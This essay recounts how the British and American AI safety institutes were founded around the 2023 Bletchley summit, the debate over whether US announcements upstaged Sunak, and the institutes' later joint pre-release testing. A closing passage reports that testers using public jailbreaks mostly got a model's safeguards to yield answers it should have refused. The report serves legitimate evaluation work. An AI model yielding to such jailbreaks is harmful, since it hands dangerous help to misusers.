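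The Americans announced their own institute on 1 November, with Harris speaking in London and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at Bletchley. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) welcomed the British institute and said the American one would be created within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. She also announced a consortium of universities, companies and non-profits to work with it, and promised a formal partnership with the British.

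Raimondo told the summit that the American institute would be a "neutral third party". Hogarth had used the same phrase in September, when he argued that someone other than the AI companies needed to develop the tests. Both meant independent of the companies rather than neutral between countries, and a government that can set up its own independent tester has little reason to prefer a foreign one.

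She also spoke openly about rivalry between nations. Bloomberg News quoted her as telling delegates that "we will compete as nations", and her prepared text went on to call for global solutions to global problems. She was probably not referring to Britain, because she was introducing a comparison with the nuclear age, when hostile superpowers had managed to cooperate.

A British official told Bloomberg News that the US government had shared its plan months earlier. If that is right, some people in Sunak's government knew well before the summit that a single hub was unlikely, while others apparently still hoped for one.

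Britain formally launched its institute on 2 November by converting the taskforce, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. In its announcement, the UK government included an endorsement from Raimondo, who said the new institute would work "in lockstep" with the American one. Ministers said Britain had already agreed to partner on testing with the American institute and the government of Singapore. Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, was more specific than Raimondo, naming the agency that would work with the British and saying they would build evaluation tools together.

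Sunak and his officials kept calling the institute a "global hub". Some officials had hoped this would mean testing models on behalf of other governments. Instead, the institute that opened on 2 November was a British body that offered to share its results and help other countries build testing teams.

Britain kept its claim to be first. On 1 November the American institute was still a plan inside an existing agency, while the British one had a team, which demonstrated its early research to delegates that day.

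### How the institutes compared

The British details below come mainly from the founding paper that the UK government presented to Parliament. The description of the American institute's purpose comes from the US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), and the figures for its funding and staff come from the Center for AI Safety.

| In November 2023 | British institute | American institute |
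|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, part of the Commerce Department |
| Purpose | Test advanced models, research ways to make them safer, and share what it learns | Help to develop standards for safety, testing and the labelling of AI content, and provide places where researchers can test models |
| Budget | £100 million for the original taskforce, then yearly funding until the end of the decade at the level of 2024–25, if still needed | No money from Congress yet |
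| Staff | Researchers with 150 years of combined experience | No staff of its own announced; about 20 people across NIST worked on emerging technologies and responsible AI |
| Legal powers | None; not a regulator | None of its own |
| Access to models | Three laboratories' voluntary promise to the taskforce | No promise announced |

The budgets differed greatly, but they are less comparable than they look. The £100 million was for a taskforce with wider aims, some of which did not move to the institute. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the department kept the jobs of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capabilities. The yearly sum was also unpublished, and depended on the institute showing that it still needed the money.

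The British government also gave the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million public computing network that was to include Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Testing a model through a chat window takes little computing power, but Hogarth wanted to run larger experiments on how models work inside, which had mostly been possible only at companies.

The two institutes had equal legal powers. Sifted's *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes* (2023) pointed out that neither could make rules. The US Commerce Department had a new power to demand reports from developers, but it assigned its Bureau of Industry and Security, rather than the institute, to collect them. An American tester would have worked in the same department as the officials who read those reports, closer than anyone in London could get, but still could not have ordered a company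 to submit a model.

### A testing team and a standards agency

The British institute was meant to test individual AI models before their release. Its staff would try to get each model to help with dangerous tasks, try to break its safeguards, and report their findings to the developer and the government.

NIST usually does a different job, working out how to measure things and publishing methods, definitions and guides that others apply. In AI, its best-known product was the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI systems. Harris said the new institute would put this framework into practice, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023).

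To find out whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, a testing team sets it some hacking tasks and reports how many it completed. A standards agency has to settle what the result means. It must decide how many attempts the model should get, whether it can use other software, and whether the testers should first remove its safeguards, as a determined criminal might. Two teams could answer these questions differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

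A testing team can start at once, which mattered in late 2023 because officials expected much stronger models within months. But other people may not be able to check or repeat its work, especially when the tests rely on secret information. A standard can improve testing everywhere, including at companies that never show a model to a government, but it takes time to develop and needs settled practice to draw on. Frontier testing had hardly any settled practice, so if NIST had standardized methods too early, companies might have spent years passing tests that missed the important dangers.

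So each approach needs the other, and from the start both institutes intended to do some of the other's work. The Commerce Department said that its institute would lead the US government's work on "evaluating the most advanced AI models", while the British planned to research better methods of evaluation and to support standardisation. The two governments could instead have divided the work, with the British finding out which tests were useful and the Americans turning those tests into standards.

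Neither institute would decide whether a company should release a model. The British paper stated that the institute's evaluations were not pass-or-fail tests, that it would not declare any system "safe", and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. The paper gave a scientific reason for some of this caution, which was that a test can miss abilities a model has, and a safeguard that nobody could break in testing may still be broken later. NIST's voluntary guidance would not tell a company whether to release a particular model.

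### Whether the executive order created the American institute

Biden's executive order did not create the institute and does not name an AI safety institute anywhere. The Commerce Department announced the institute two days after he signed the order, under the heading "At the Direction of President Biden". In the order, Biden gave the Commerce Secretary tasks, including several to carry out through NIST: writing guidelines for red-teaming, creating benchmarks for judging whether a model has dangerous abilities, and helping to provide testing environments.

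The department then set up an institute to do this work, saying that the institute would "support the responsibilities assigned to the Department of Commerce" by the order. Raimondo said at Bletchley that it would fulfil the order's priorities. The institute's announced purposes closely follow the order's list, including the standards for identifying AI-made content.

The distinction helps to explain why the institute outlived Trump's revocation of the order. But Congress had not founded the institute either, so no law protected it, and in its first weeks it had no budget. Biden's officials had created it by administrative decision, and a later administration could change it in the same way. The British institute was no safer, because it also had no law protecting it.

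### The testing statement of 2 November

On the summit's second day, Sunak chaired a closed meeting on testing with a smaller group than had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The resulting document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) and the European Union. It also lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Clifford counted nine companies, probably because Google DeepMind is part of Google. All nine were American except Mistral, which was French.

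The document is an unsigned chair's statement, in which the host sets out what the participants recognised and what the governments planned to do. Some early accounts overstated its status. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, described a joint commitment on testing by 28 governments, including China, Brazil and India. He seems to have confused the statement with the Bletchley Declaration.

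Clifford told MPs that China was absent because the British had always meant to keep this session for like-minded countries that already cooperated on security, not because the Chinese had refused anything. He said that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and western ones did not serve customers in China, so the two groups were "in two separate universes". Aaron Bell, a Conservative member of the committee, replied that this could change. Clifford thought it unlikely that Chinese models would ever come under the same testing regime, which would have kept a British hub from testing models from the whole world.

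#### What governments accepted

The governments recognised their growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models before and after release. They planned to invest in testing, work towards shared methods, and, if it was safe, share results with other countries where a company would deploy the model. Common standards would follow "in due course".

The statement went against the idea of a hub more directly than anything Raimondo said, because governments accepted responsibility, under their own laws, for seeing that models "developed within their countries" were tested. Since eight of the nine companies were American, the main responsibility fell to Washington. Britain's clearest claim was to Google DeepMind in London. The statement also preserved governments' right to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries. That gave Britain a sound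 basis for testing foreign models but no special position, since every country with internet users could claim the same right.

#### What companies agreed to

The companies agreed to less in writing than the publicity suggested. They acknowledged that developers are responsible for testing their models and reducing the risks, and agreed with governments that collaboration on testing was important. The statement does not commit any company to give a government an unreleased model, wait for test results or act on them.

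British officials described a firmer agreement. Sunak called it a "landmark agreement" and said that companies had agreed to "deepen access" to their models, according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Clifford told MPs that the companies would work with governments, including national security bodies, to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. Perrigo (2023) was more sceptical in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, noting that Sunak had not explained how the agreement differed, if at all, from the promise of access he had announced in June, or whether governments would receive the models' weights.

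The institute's founding paper supports Perrigo's doubts. In it, ministers recalled that companies had pledged access to the taskforce and wrote that "we will seek" the same for the institute, which is cautious wording for something the companies had supposedly just agreed to. The companies may have given private assurances that officials did not want to publish. Clifford did refer to existing access agreements between the companies and the new institute, which included the promise not to log government tests.

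Clifford also described a principle that would have been worth putting in the statement, which was that testers should get at least as much access to a model as the public will get. If a company plans to offer only a chatbot, testing the chatbot may be enough. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), testers need to fine-tune it too, because someone could use fine-tuning to teach it harmful skills. If the company will publish the full model, testers need all of it. He said there was agreement on this, but that many companies would think it did not go far enough.

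#### Why governments wanted to test at all

Sunak said that until then "the only people testing the safety of new AI models" had been the companies developing them. This was a slight exaggeration, because ARC Evals had tested models for two of the companies. But outsiders who tested models did so at the companies' invitation, and governments had no part.

Clifford's better argument was about competition. He told MPs that OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, mostly with its own staff. He thought this was responsible, but possible only because OpenAI had no serious rival with a similar product. By late 2023 several companies were racing to release chatbots, and each month of testing delayed sales. A company that was careful in 2022 could face heavy pressure to be less careful in 2024, even if nobody there had changed their mind about the risks. Government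 testing would help most if it applied to every company, because none would then lose time to its rivals.

The main objection to voluntary testing is that a company under pressure to release early is also under pressure to give testers only a few days with the model, or to drop out. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, made a similar point in one of the supportive quotations in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. He said voluntary commitments were good but would "not be meaningful without more accountability".

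The statement was voluntary partly because there was almost no relevant law. Governments promised to act under their own legal frameworks, but in November 2023 Britain had none for frontier models, the EU had not finished its AI Act, and the American order required reports but not government tests. Binding rules would have needed a treaty or new laws in each country. Sunak did not want such rules yet, and he had less than five months between announcing the summit and hosting it.

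### Whether the hub's failure was a British defeat

The outcome was a defeat for the officials who had wanted the hub and had hoped that allies would support a British body to test everyone's models. They left Bletchley with one of two national institutes, and the other belonged to the United States, which had authority over nearly all the developers. Bloomberg News concluded that the United States was reluctant to give up much of the leadership to its close ally. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, an article for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Gill (2023) wrote that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's ambition to lead. He thought Britain had little chance of leading any system of rules that included the United States and should try to keep an influential seat at the table.

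But Gill was fairly positive about what Sunak did get. The week after the summit, he wrote that the testing agreement, the permanent institute and the other announcements would have looked, two weeks earlier, like the upper end of what was plausible. Clifford similarly told MPs that the results were near the upper end of what the government had hoped for in the summer.

Even if Washington had stayed out of testing, France, Germany and the European Commission did not sound ready to hand the work to London. The French government answered the British launch by pointing to testing facilities and programmes that it already supported. Germany responded coolly, saying it was "interestedly taking notice" of the institute and looked forward to exploring possible cooperation. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, told Sifted that the EU would have a permanent research structure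 under its own AI law, which would have to cooperate with the British and American institutes.

Cuéllar saw the two institutes as the first in a global network and called the summit a major diplomatic achievement. He had reason to judge both favorably, since he led the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank that had advised the British on the summit and on the idea of an institute. Still, there is a good case for two institutes. When testers find nothing dangerous, the model may be harmless or the tests may be poor, and a separate team using other methods can help show which. Each government can also use its own secret information without sharing it. A single hub would also have been vulnerable to a change of government in one country, and both countries had elections due within about a year.

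The duplication also had drawbacks. Hogarth called frontier researchers some of the hardest people in the world to hire, and now two allied governments would be trying to hire them. Companies might face two sets of tests in the busy weeks before a release. Countries too small to afford an institute would probably have gained more from a shared one. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, told Sifted that she would have preferred a pooled effort, closer to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments.

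The Bletchley summit did make Britain a kind of hub, though for research and not for testing. The participating countries agreed to support a report on the state of the science, with Bengio as chair and a panel of advisers drawn from those countries. The British institute would house the report's secretariat. Britain could take this role probably because it required so little of other governments. The report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations, so no country had to share secrets or give up control over its companies.

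Britain probably never had the option of a working testing hub. If the United States had declined to take part, the hub would have been the British institute under a grander name, still relying on the goodwill of American companies. Although Britain lost the chance to be indispensable, a second institute in Washington left it better off than such a hub would have, because the American government now had staff who understood the work and a reason to help with it.

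Sunak said at his closing press conference that the American institute was "a very welcome development" and that Britain had wanted the summit to lead to close work between the two. That cannot have been the whole truth for some of his officials, but it fits what others were doing. An official involved in the talks told Sifted on 1 November that the British would spend the next day trying to persuade more countries to found their own institutes. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, told Perrigo that Britain's approach was about "sharing" and not "hoarding".

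The arrangement outlasted the summit. In May 2024, in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same ten countries and the EU acknowledged the Bletchley testing statement and affirmed the importance of working together. By then Britain and the United States had also signed a memorandum on their partnership, which Raimondo, in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, called the culmination of the commitment she had made at Bletchley.

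## Was the timing meant to upstage the summit?

The Biden administration made three announcements in the week of Sunak's summit: the executive order and, two days later, Harris's speech and the American institute. Sunak's officials could reasonably have felt upstaged. It is harder to say whether the Americans intended that, and the answer may differ for the order, the speech and the institute.

Four explanations are plausible, and more than one could be partly true.

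| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate upstaging: American officials chose dates and places to take attention from Sunak | Dates set after the British had set theirs, and little warning | Early notice, or announcements that helped the host |
| Prior coordination: the two governments planned the week together | Notice early enough for either side to object, and signs that one of them adjusted | British officials learning of American plans from the press |
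| Domestic timetable: the White House happened to finish its work that week | Drafting that began before Sunak announced the summit, and a date that depended on when the text was ready | A date fixed first, with officials hurrying to meet it |
| Cooperation on policy with rivalry for credit | Shared plans, but separate stages and competing claims to lead | Either side passing up attention it could have had |

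### How Biden came to promise an order

The work behind the order began before anyone had announced a summit. In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, took a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden what AI could do, as Levy (2024) recounts in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*. Biden had put his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, in charge of AI strategy. According to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, Reed invited three experts from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit he had helped to set up. They warned him that new tools could imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed repeated that example in October, when he told reporters how impressed and alarmed Biden had been.

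*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes months of meetings in between. Biden's science council and his cabinet each discussed AI twice, and in June he told civil society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. Aides quoted in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) said Barack Obama helped with the drafting. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, later said on the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that the order built on the companies' voluntary commitments, which he traced to their chief executives' visit in May.

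The White House announced in July that an order was coming. British ministers published the summit's dates in August. In September Biden said he would act "this fall", according to a Washington Post article reprinted in News India Times as *White House to unveil sweeping AI executive order next week*. So the White House promised an order before it could have known the dates, but Biden promised one for the autumn after they were public.

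Biden also had plenty of domestic reasons to hurry. He thought the government had acted too late on social media, and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled him saying that they could not move "at a normal government pace" on AI. Unions and civil rights groups wanted action on bias and jobs. Congress had only begun debating AI laws, and the House had spent part of October trying to choose a speaker. Biden would almost certainly have signed a similar order without the summit.

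### Why he signed it on 30 October

The domestic explanation accounts less well for the exact day. On the evening of Tuesday 24 October, the White House sent out invitations to an AI event the following Monday. People familiar with the plans told the Washington Post that the order was not yet final and that the timing could still change. On Thursday, the day of Sunak's speech at the Royal Society, Biden went through the order with his aides in a meeting that was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70. Governments often schedule an event before the text is final, so this doesn't prove much by itself. Still, the White House had picked a day and was working towards it, which one would not expect if the order had simply happened to be ready that week.

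Axios (2023) wrote on 25 October that the release was "timed just before" Harris's expected trip. This could mean that the date was chosen because of the trip, or only that it fell shortly before it. The White House declined to comment.

Harris's aides told Politico that she did not like to go on foreign trips empty-handed. Several officials said she had pushed colleagues to ensure she had announcements to make and a finished order to promote. One recalled her asking in June for a timeline that would get the order done as fast as possible. The article, by Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt, appeared on the first day of the summit and is reprinted in the Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024).

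The official may have had the month wrong. In the same account, Harris says that the White House has already announced the order, but it did not do so until July. June would fit Sunak's recollection, though. In *AI's Mythos Moment*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast Tools and Weapons, he said that when he met Biden in Washington, Biden promised to send the vice president. But the joint plan they published on 8 June promised only high-level attendance, and the White House did not confirm Harris's visit until 26 October, so Sunak may be combining memories of several conversations. If he remembered correctly, Harris had nearly five months to work out what she would bring to the summit.

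The account from Harris's aides is the best available evidence about the date, and it makes pure coincidence hard to believe. It does not establish that anyone wanted to embarrass Sunak. Harris may have wanted to arrive with a finished policy and given no thought to how that would make him look.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, saw the order as something for Britain to be proud of. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he complained that gloom about Britain had led the media to say the Americans had "upstaged" the summit. He thought a more optimistic country might have said that a smaller power's initiative had acted as a "forcing function" on a superpower, meaning that it gave Washington a deadline. Martin supported the summit and offered no inside knowledge of the White House,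 but what Harris's aides said about her pushing for a finished order is what we would expect if he was right.

The choice of Monday also counts slightly against the upstaging theory. A signing ceremony on 1 or 2 November would have hurt Sunak more, since television news would have had to choose between the White House and Bletchley Park. By signing on 30 October, Biden avoided having the order compete directly with the two-day summit, though Harris and Raimondo then used the first day. The Monday signing did get the order into articles previewing the summit. The BBC's *US announces 'strongest global action yet' on AI safety* included a section on whether the order undermined the British event, and ended with the question of how much would be left to discuss there.

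### The other meetings that week

The G7 published its code of conduct for AI developers on the day Biden signed the order. A Council of Europe committee had met the week before to negotiate an AI treaty, a United Nations committee was about to adopt a draft resolution on autonomous weapons, and the European Union was close to finishing its AI Act. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told VentureBeat that she and her colleagues had started calling this activity the "World Cup" of AI policy. The Logic, a Canadian news site, described several countries competing to lead the conversation on regulation.

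Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar, found the order's timing more interesting than its contents. In Verfassungsblog's *Biden, Bletchley, and the emerging international law of AI* (2023), she argued that an international law of AI was beginning to form and that governments were rushing to take positions before others did. In her view, Biden was addressing several forums at once, and the United States had "effectively claimed back leadership" among regulators. She had no evidence from inside the White House either, but her argument explains why an American official might have wanted the order out by the end of October even without Sunak's summit.

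The G7 is the most likely of these other audiences. Its code shared principles with the order but was entirely voluntary, so Biden could show his G7 partners that the United States had gone further. His praise for the code at the signing ceremony would fit this explanation. Shortly before the signing, a senior official quoted by the news site Semafor called AI "a global matter" and not just an American one.

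Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said that Sunak had chosen extreme risks for the summit partly to avoid duplicating work in forums such as the G7, according to a Washington Post article reprinted as ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). Biden's order was so broad that it was bound to overlap with both the G7's subject and Sunak's. Because the order had so many audiences, it is less likely that Biden picked the date because of Britain alone. But that doesn't explain why Harris insisted on having a finished order for her trip to London.

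### Why Harris spoke at the embassy

The speech is the strongest evidence of rivalry. Harris was going to Bletchley the next day and could have made her argument there. Bloomberg News reported that she spoke away from the conference "to allow for more press attention", and that her team was pleased with the coverage. The White House then circulated a list of favourable stories, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *ICYMI*. The first item was an Associated Press headline about the summit's work on cutting-edge dangers, followed by Harris saying that more had to happen "right now".

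Harris's aides told Politico that she had intended to tell the world, including Britain, that the American approach should be everyone's blueprint. "You're picking up what we're putting down," one White House official said. Politico accepted this reading and opened its article with "Kamala just showed Rishi who's boss." The aides' account is consistent with the briefing that her office had sent to reporters before the speech.

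The aides were talking to political reporters about a vice president who would be on the ballot a year later, so they had a strong reason to make her sound forceful. The Tech Oversight Project, an American campaign group, reprinted the article as praise for Harris in July 2024, when she was seeking support for her presidential run. The aides' comments are good evidence that her office wanted attention and credit, but weaker evidence about the officials who drafted the order or planned the institute, who may have had other aims.

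Harris's office did not try to sabotage the summit either. Before the event, critics complained that the British would fill the room with industry leaders. ITPro Today, citing an anonymous source, reported that Harris's office had helped to ensure that civil society leaders were invited. Those expected to attend included Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, the researcher Deb Raji, and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. Sunak may not have wanted this help, and the new guests were likely to care about the same everyday harms as Harris. But if her office had wanted the summit to fail, it would have left him to face the criticism.

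The two leaders were polite when they met in Downing Street later on 1 November. Harris thanked Sunak for hosting the summit (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*). The UK government's *PM meeting with US Vice President Kamala Harris* (2023) says that they discussed frontier AI, "including issues like bias and disinformation", which Harris had just accused others of neglecting. Such statements are courtesies, but this one suggests that British officials preferred to incorporate her argument rather than respond to it.

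### What outsiders made of it

Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, gave the harshest expert verdict. He told Bloomberg News that the United States "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing "insensitive", because Sunak had been trying to show the world that Britain was in the lead. Insensitive timing need not be deliberate, though. Menon was describing its effect on Sunak and gave no evidence about what American officials had intended.

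Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House told the BBC before the summit opened that the order was "really important" but did not necessarily fit Britain's aims for the event. He saw the Americans' mention of the summit under a heading about advancing American leadership abroad as a sign that they knew they were the big player. The mention is in the fact sheet that the White House issued with the order, not in the order itself as he thought, so it was a choice by press officers and is slightly weaker evidence for his reading. His broader point, that American companies were driving the technology, would have been true whatever day Biden signed the order.

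Some comparisons between Biden's order and the summit hurt Sunak more than the dates did, and Biden could have invited them even by signing in September or December. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told the BBC that the order covered current and long-term risks and had some enforcement power, though probably not enough, while the summit had narrowed its focus and its authority was unclear. Nover's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?* quotes Dev Saxena of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who gave Downing Street credit for "a great event" but said the White House had produced the most detailed set of AI policies in the history of the American executive.

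To the American right, the two governments looked like partners. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized the order together with the administration's talks with the British at the summit, and said America was shooting itself in the foot.

If the Americans meant to upstage the summit, they had limited success. Science|Business thought the summit was probably the most eye-catching of the week's events because it had brought Western and Chinese officials together. Even Politico, which emphasized American power, called the agreement between the United States, the EU and China a diplomatic coup for the British.

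### Advance notice of the American institute

The evidence of coordination is strongest for the institute. The British official who told Bloomberg News about the months of notice also said the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. An American official said the administration had worked "very closely" with Britain on the summit and on its policy announcements. This appears to cover the order and the speech too, but it is much vaguer, because working "very closely" could mean anything from agreeing on the contents in August to telephoning the night before.

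Raimondo's behaviour supports the British official's account. By announcing the institute at Sunak's summit and promising partnership, she gave him a result he could point to on the first day. A Financial Times column, reposted by Today in the Markets, described the United States as emulating the British example, an interpretation very favourable to Sunak. If Raimondo had wanted to take the idea from him, she could have announced her institute at the White House on Monday.

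If the Americans had told Britain months earlier, as the official said, Sunak's government knew that a second institute was coming when he announced the "world's first" on 26 October. Paul Rennie, who led the global economy group at the British embassy in Washington, recorded an interview with the Washington AI Network (2023) the same day. He too called the British institute "a global first", and he did not mention an American one. He may not have been told about it, or he may have been keeping it secret for the Americans. Sunak may have made his announcement six days before the summit to get ahead of Raimondo, which would mean that the British were also choosing dates with credit in mind, but there is no direct evidence for that.

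Buchanan said in 2024 that the American institute "came out of the executive order". This need not contradict the British official's account. The White House had been planning the order since at least July, so the idea for an institute could have emerged during the drafting and come up in talks with London by September. In that case, "months" probably meant only a few.

Rennie was relaxed about the order itself. His interviewer opened by counting down to the signing on 30 October, and Rennie did not complain about the date. He expected America to "find its path" through executive orders and legislation, and described the White House commitments, Sunak's summit and Japan's work in the G7 as steps in one effort. When Biden signed, the British ambassador, Karen Pierce, called the new measures an important contribution to a "shared international agenda on AI safety". Neither of them sounded surprised.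 But Rennie spoke two days after the invitations went out, so his calm shows only that the embassy knew about the signing once it had been reported.

### "We will compete as nations"

In Bloomberg News' article about American reluctance to let Britain lead, Raimondo's remark that "we will compete as nations" sounds like a warning to Sunak. Her prepared speech acknowledges competition but emphasizes the need for global solutions: "Even as nations compete vigorously, we can and must search for global solutions". *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, a November 2023 account of the summit, also has her saying the prepared words on stage. Either Bloomberg's reporter wrote down a loose version, or Raimondo departed from her text at some point and the other account quoted the published speech.

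Raimondo's remark about competing nations should not count as evidence that the United States was competing with Britain. Its place in the speech matters more than its exact words. She discussed the two institutes first, then said that the work did not end with Britain and the United States. Only after that did she mention competing nations, and she went on to urge every country to keep dangerous AI out of "the wrong hands". China's vice minister for science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke from the same stage. Raimondo had already discussed Britain as a partner, and the competitors were other countries.

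### Why both governments denied any tension

Politico's podcast asked Sunak whether Washington had upstaged him. He said he thought "the opposite" and was really pleased that the Americans had "taken this moment" to release the order and give the speech. He would probably have said this whatever he believed. His party was far behind in the polls, with an election due by January 2025, and Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, told Nover that Sunak needed the summit to look like a success at home. Complaining would have shifted attention to a quarrel with the guest whose attendance mattered most. American officials also had nothing to gain by admitting that they had overshadowed an ally's event, and Raimondo would soon need British testers.

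So the reassurances carry little weight, and what people said against their own interest is more useful evidence. Sunak said that the Americans had taken the moment of the summit, so he accepted that they had chosen the timing and that it was not a coincidence. Harris's aides admitted that Britain was among the countries she wanted to instruct, though another official in the same article tried to soften this by stressing how much the two allies agreed on.

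Cooperation on policy combined with rivalry for credit fits these facts better than the other explanations. This explanation warrants a little suspicion because it is compatible with both friendly and unfriendly behaviour, which makes it difficult to refute. Its one testable implication is that neither side would pass up attention, and Raimondo came close to contradicting it by announcing the institute at Bletchley. The rivalry seems to have been mainly in Harris's office and Downing Street, while the Commerce Department behaved more like a partner.

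### What the participants said later

Sunak's 2026 interview is the fullest later account from either side, and he does not raise the timing. Asked whether he had met any big pushback over the summit, he remembered only nervous officials in Britain who doubted he could organise it in time. He called Biden's support "very helpful". He also said he had consulted Biden, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan about inviting China, because he wanted the two governments to agree. If that is accurate, Britain consulted Washington on the most delicate decision about the guest list, and the two governments coordinated more substantially than the unnamed officials described in 2023.

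The setting was friendly, as his interviewer was Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who had attended the summit, and Sunak was by then an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. His one complaint about how others had handled AI safety was that some people had used it to pursue "slightly more social or socioeconomic issues", which had turned a national security question into a party-political one. He named nobody and was speaking about American politics in general, but the complaint fairly describes what Harris did in London. Evidently he minded, or came to mind, the breadth of the agenda more than the timing.

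Buchanan did not discuss the timing in 2024 either. He said that the administration had been involved in all the summits, and he credited the Bletchley Declaration with setting out key principles. Neither man said when Washington told Downing Street that Biden would sign the order on 30 October. Sunak would have had time to object or move his own announcements if he had been told in September, but probably only time to prepare a polite statement if he had been told on 24 October, when the invitations went out.

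## Joint testing and who sees new models first

On 1 April 2024 Raimondo and Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding in Washington to create the partnership that Raimondo had promised at Bletchley. They left open which government would test a company's new model and whether the other would have to wait. For two years that depended mostly on the companies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models first.

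### The memorandum of 1 April 2024

The British institute, AISI, said that under the agreement the two bodies would test advanced models together, share research and access to models, and let experts transfer between them. The governments planned at least one joint testing exercise on a model already available to the public, but promised only to explore staff exchanges.

Starting with a public model was easy, because anyone can test one without asking its developer. Sharing access to unreleased models was harder, because neither government could give the other access unless the company agreed.

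The memorandum of understanding recorded what the two governments intended to do, and neither could take the other to court for breaking it. No company had signed it, and neither government announced a rule about who would test new models first.

Raimondo said at the signing that the institutes would stay "aligned and coordinated to the greatest extent possible", which left each of them room to act independently. She described their work as covering "the full spectrum" of risks to national security and society, much as Harris had described AI safety five months earlier. Britain had signed early, but Raimondo expected more partnerships to follow and form a network with "numerous linkages" between scientific bodies. She was leaving for Belgium that Wednesday to discuss AI at a ministerial meeting.

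### Companies that kept Britain waiting

Later that April, ten months after Sunak announced the three laboratories' promise of access, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models without first showing them to the British institute. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without a prior British test. Google DeepMind had done more than the others.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, said companies could not jump through hoops in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

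Clegg's preference made commercial sense. An American company has to deal with Washington anyway, and in the spring of 2024 the Commerce Department could still demand test results under Biden's executive order. A company might also hope that other governments would accept an American test. A British test didn't give it the right to sell anything or protect it from American rules.

The British institute was ready to test new models before the American one. In June 2024 Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch, and it shared its results with the American institute under the memorandum. The Americans did not sign their own access agreement with Anthropic until August, so they had to rely on British work for that model. This is much better evidence of coordination than anything the two governments said about each other at Bletchley.

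### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes then went beyond the exercise they had planned and tested two unreleased models together. These were an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and o1, which OpenAI fully released on 5 December. The institutes published their reports on 19 November and 18 December, four weeks after the first release and 13 days after the second.

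| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Tested | Tested |
| Cyberattacks | Tested | Tested |
| Software and AI development | Tested | Tested |
| Safeguards against misuse | Tested | Not tested |
| American hacking test, 40 challenges | 32.5% (13 solved) | 45% (18 solved) |
| Best comparison model on the same test | 35% (14 solved) | 35% (14 solved) |

In a hacking challenge, the model gets software tools and has to break into a system or crack a code to find hidden text. US testers took their 40 challenges from public competitions. UK testers used a separate set, some of it private, and rated each task by the skill a person would need to complete it.

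Having both public and private tests helped. Other researchers can repeat a public test, but a private test avoids the risk that a developer has trained its model, perhaps by accident, on pages that contain the answers.

The scores were not alarming. The upgraded Sonnet solved one fewer challenge than the best model the testers compared it with, and o1 solved four more, with each challenge worth 2.5 percentage points. o1 also solved three cryptography problems that none of the other models had solved. Both institutes warned that their findings were preliminary and that they had limited time and resources.

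The test of Sonnet's safeguards was more worrying. Both teams tried jailbreaks that were already public, and in most cases they got answers the model should have refused. They tested the safeguards built into the model, but a company can add others, such as filters that block dangerous replies.

The institutes overlapped more than they divided the work, since both covered the same broad areas with different tests. They did exchange results, however.

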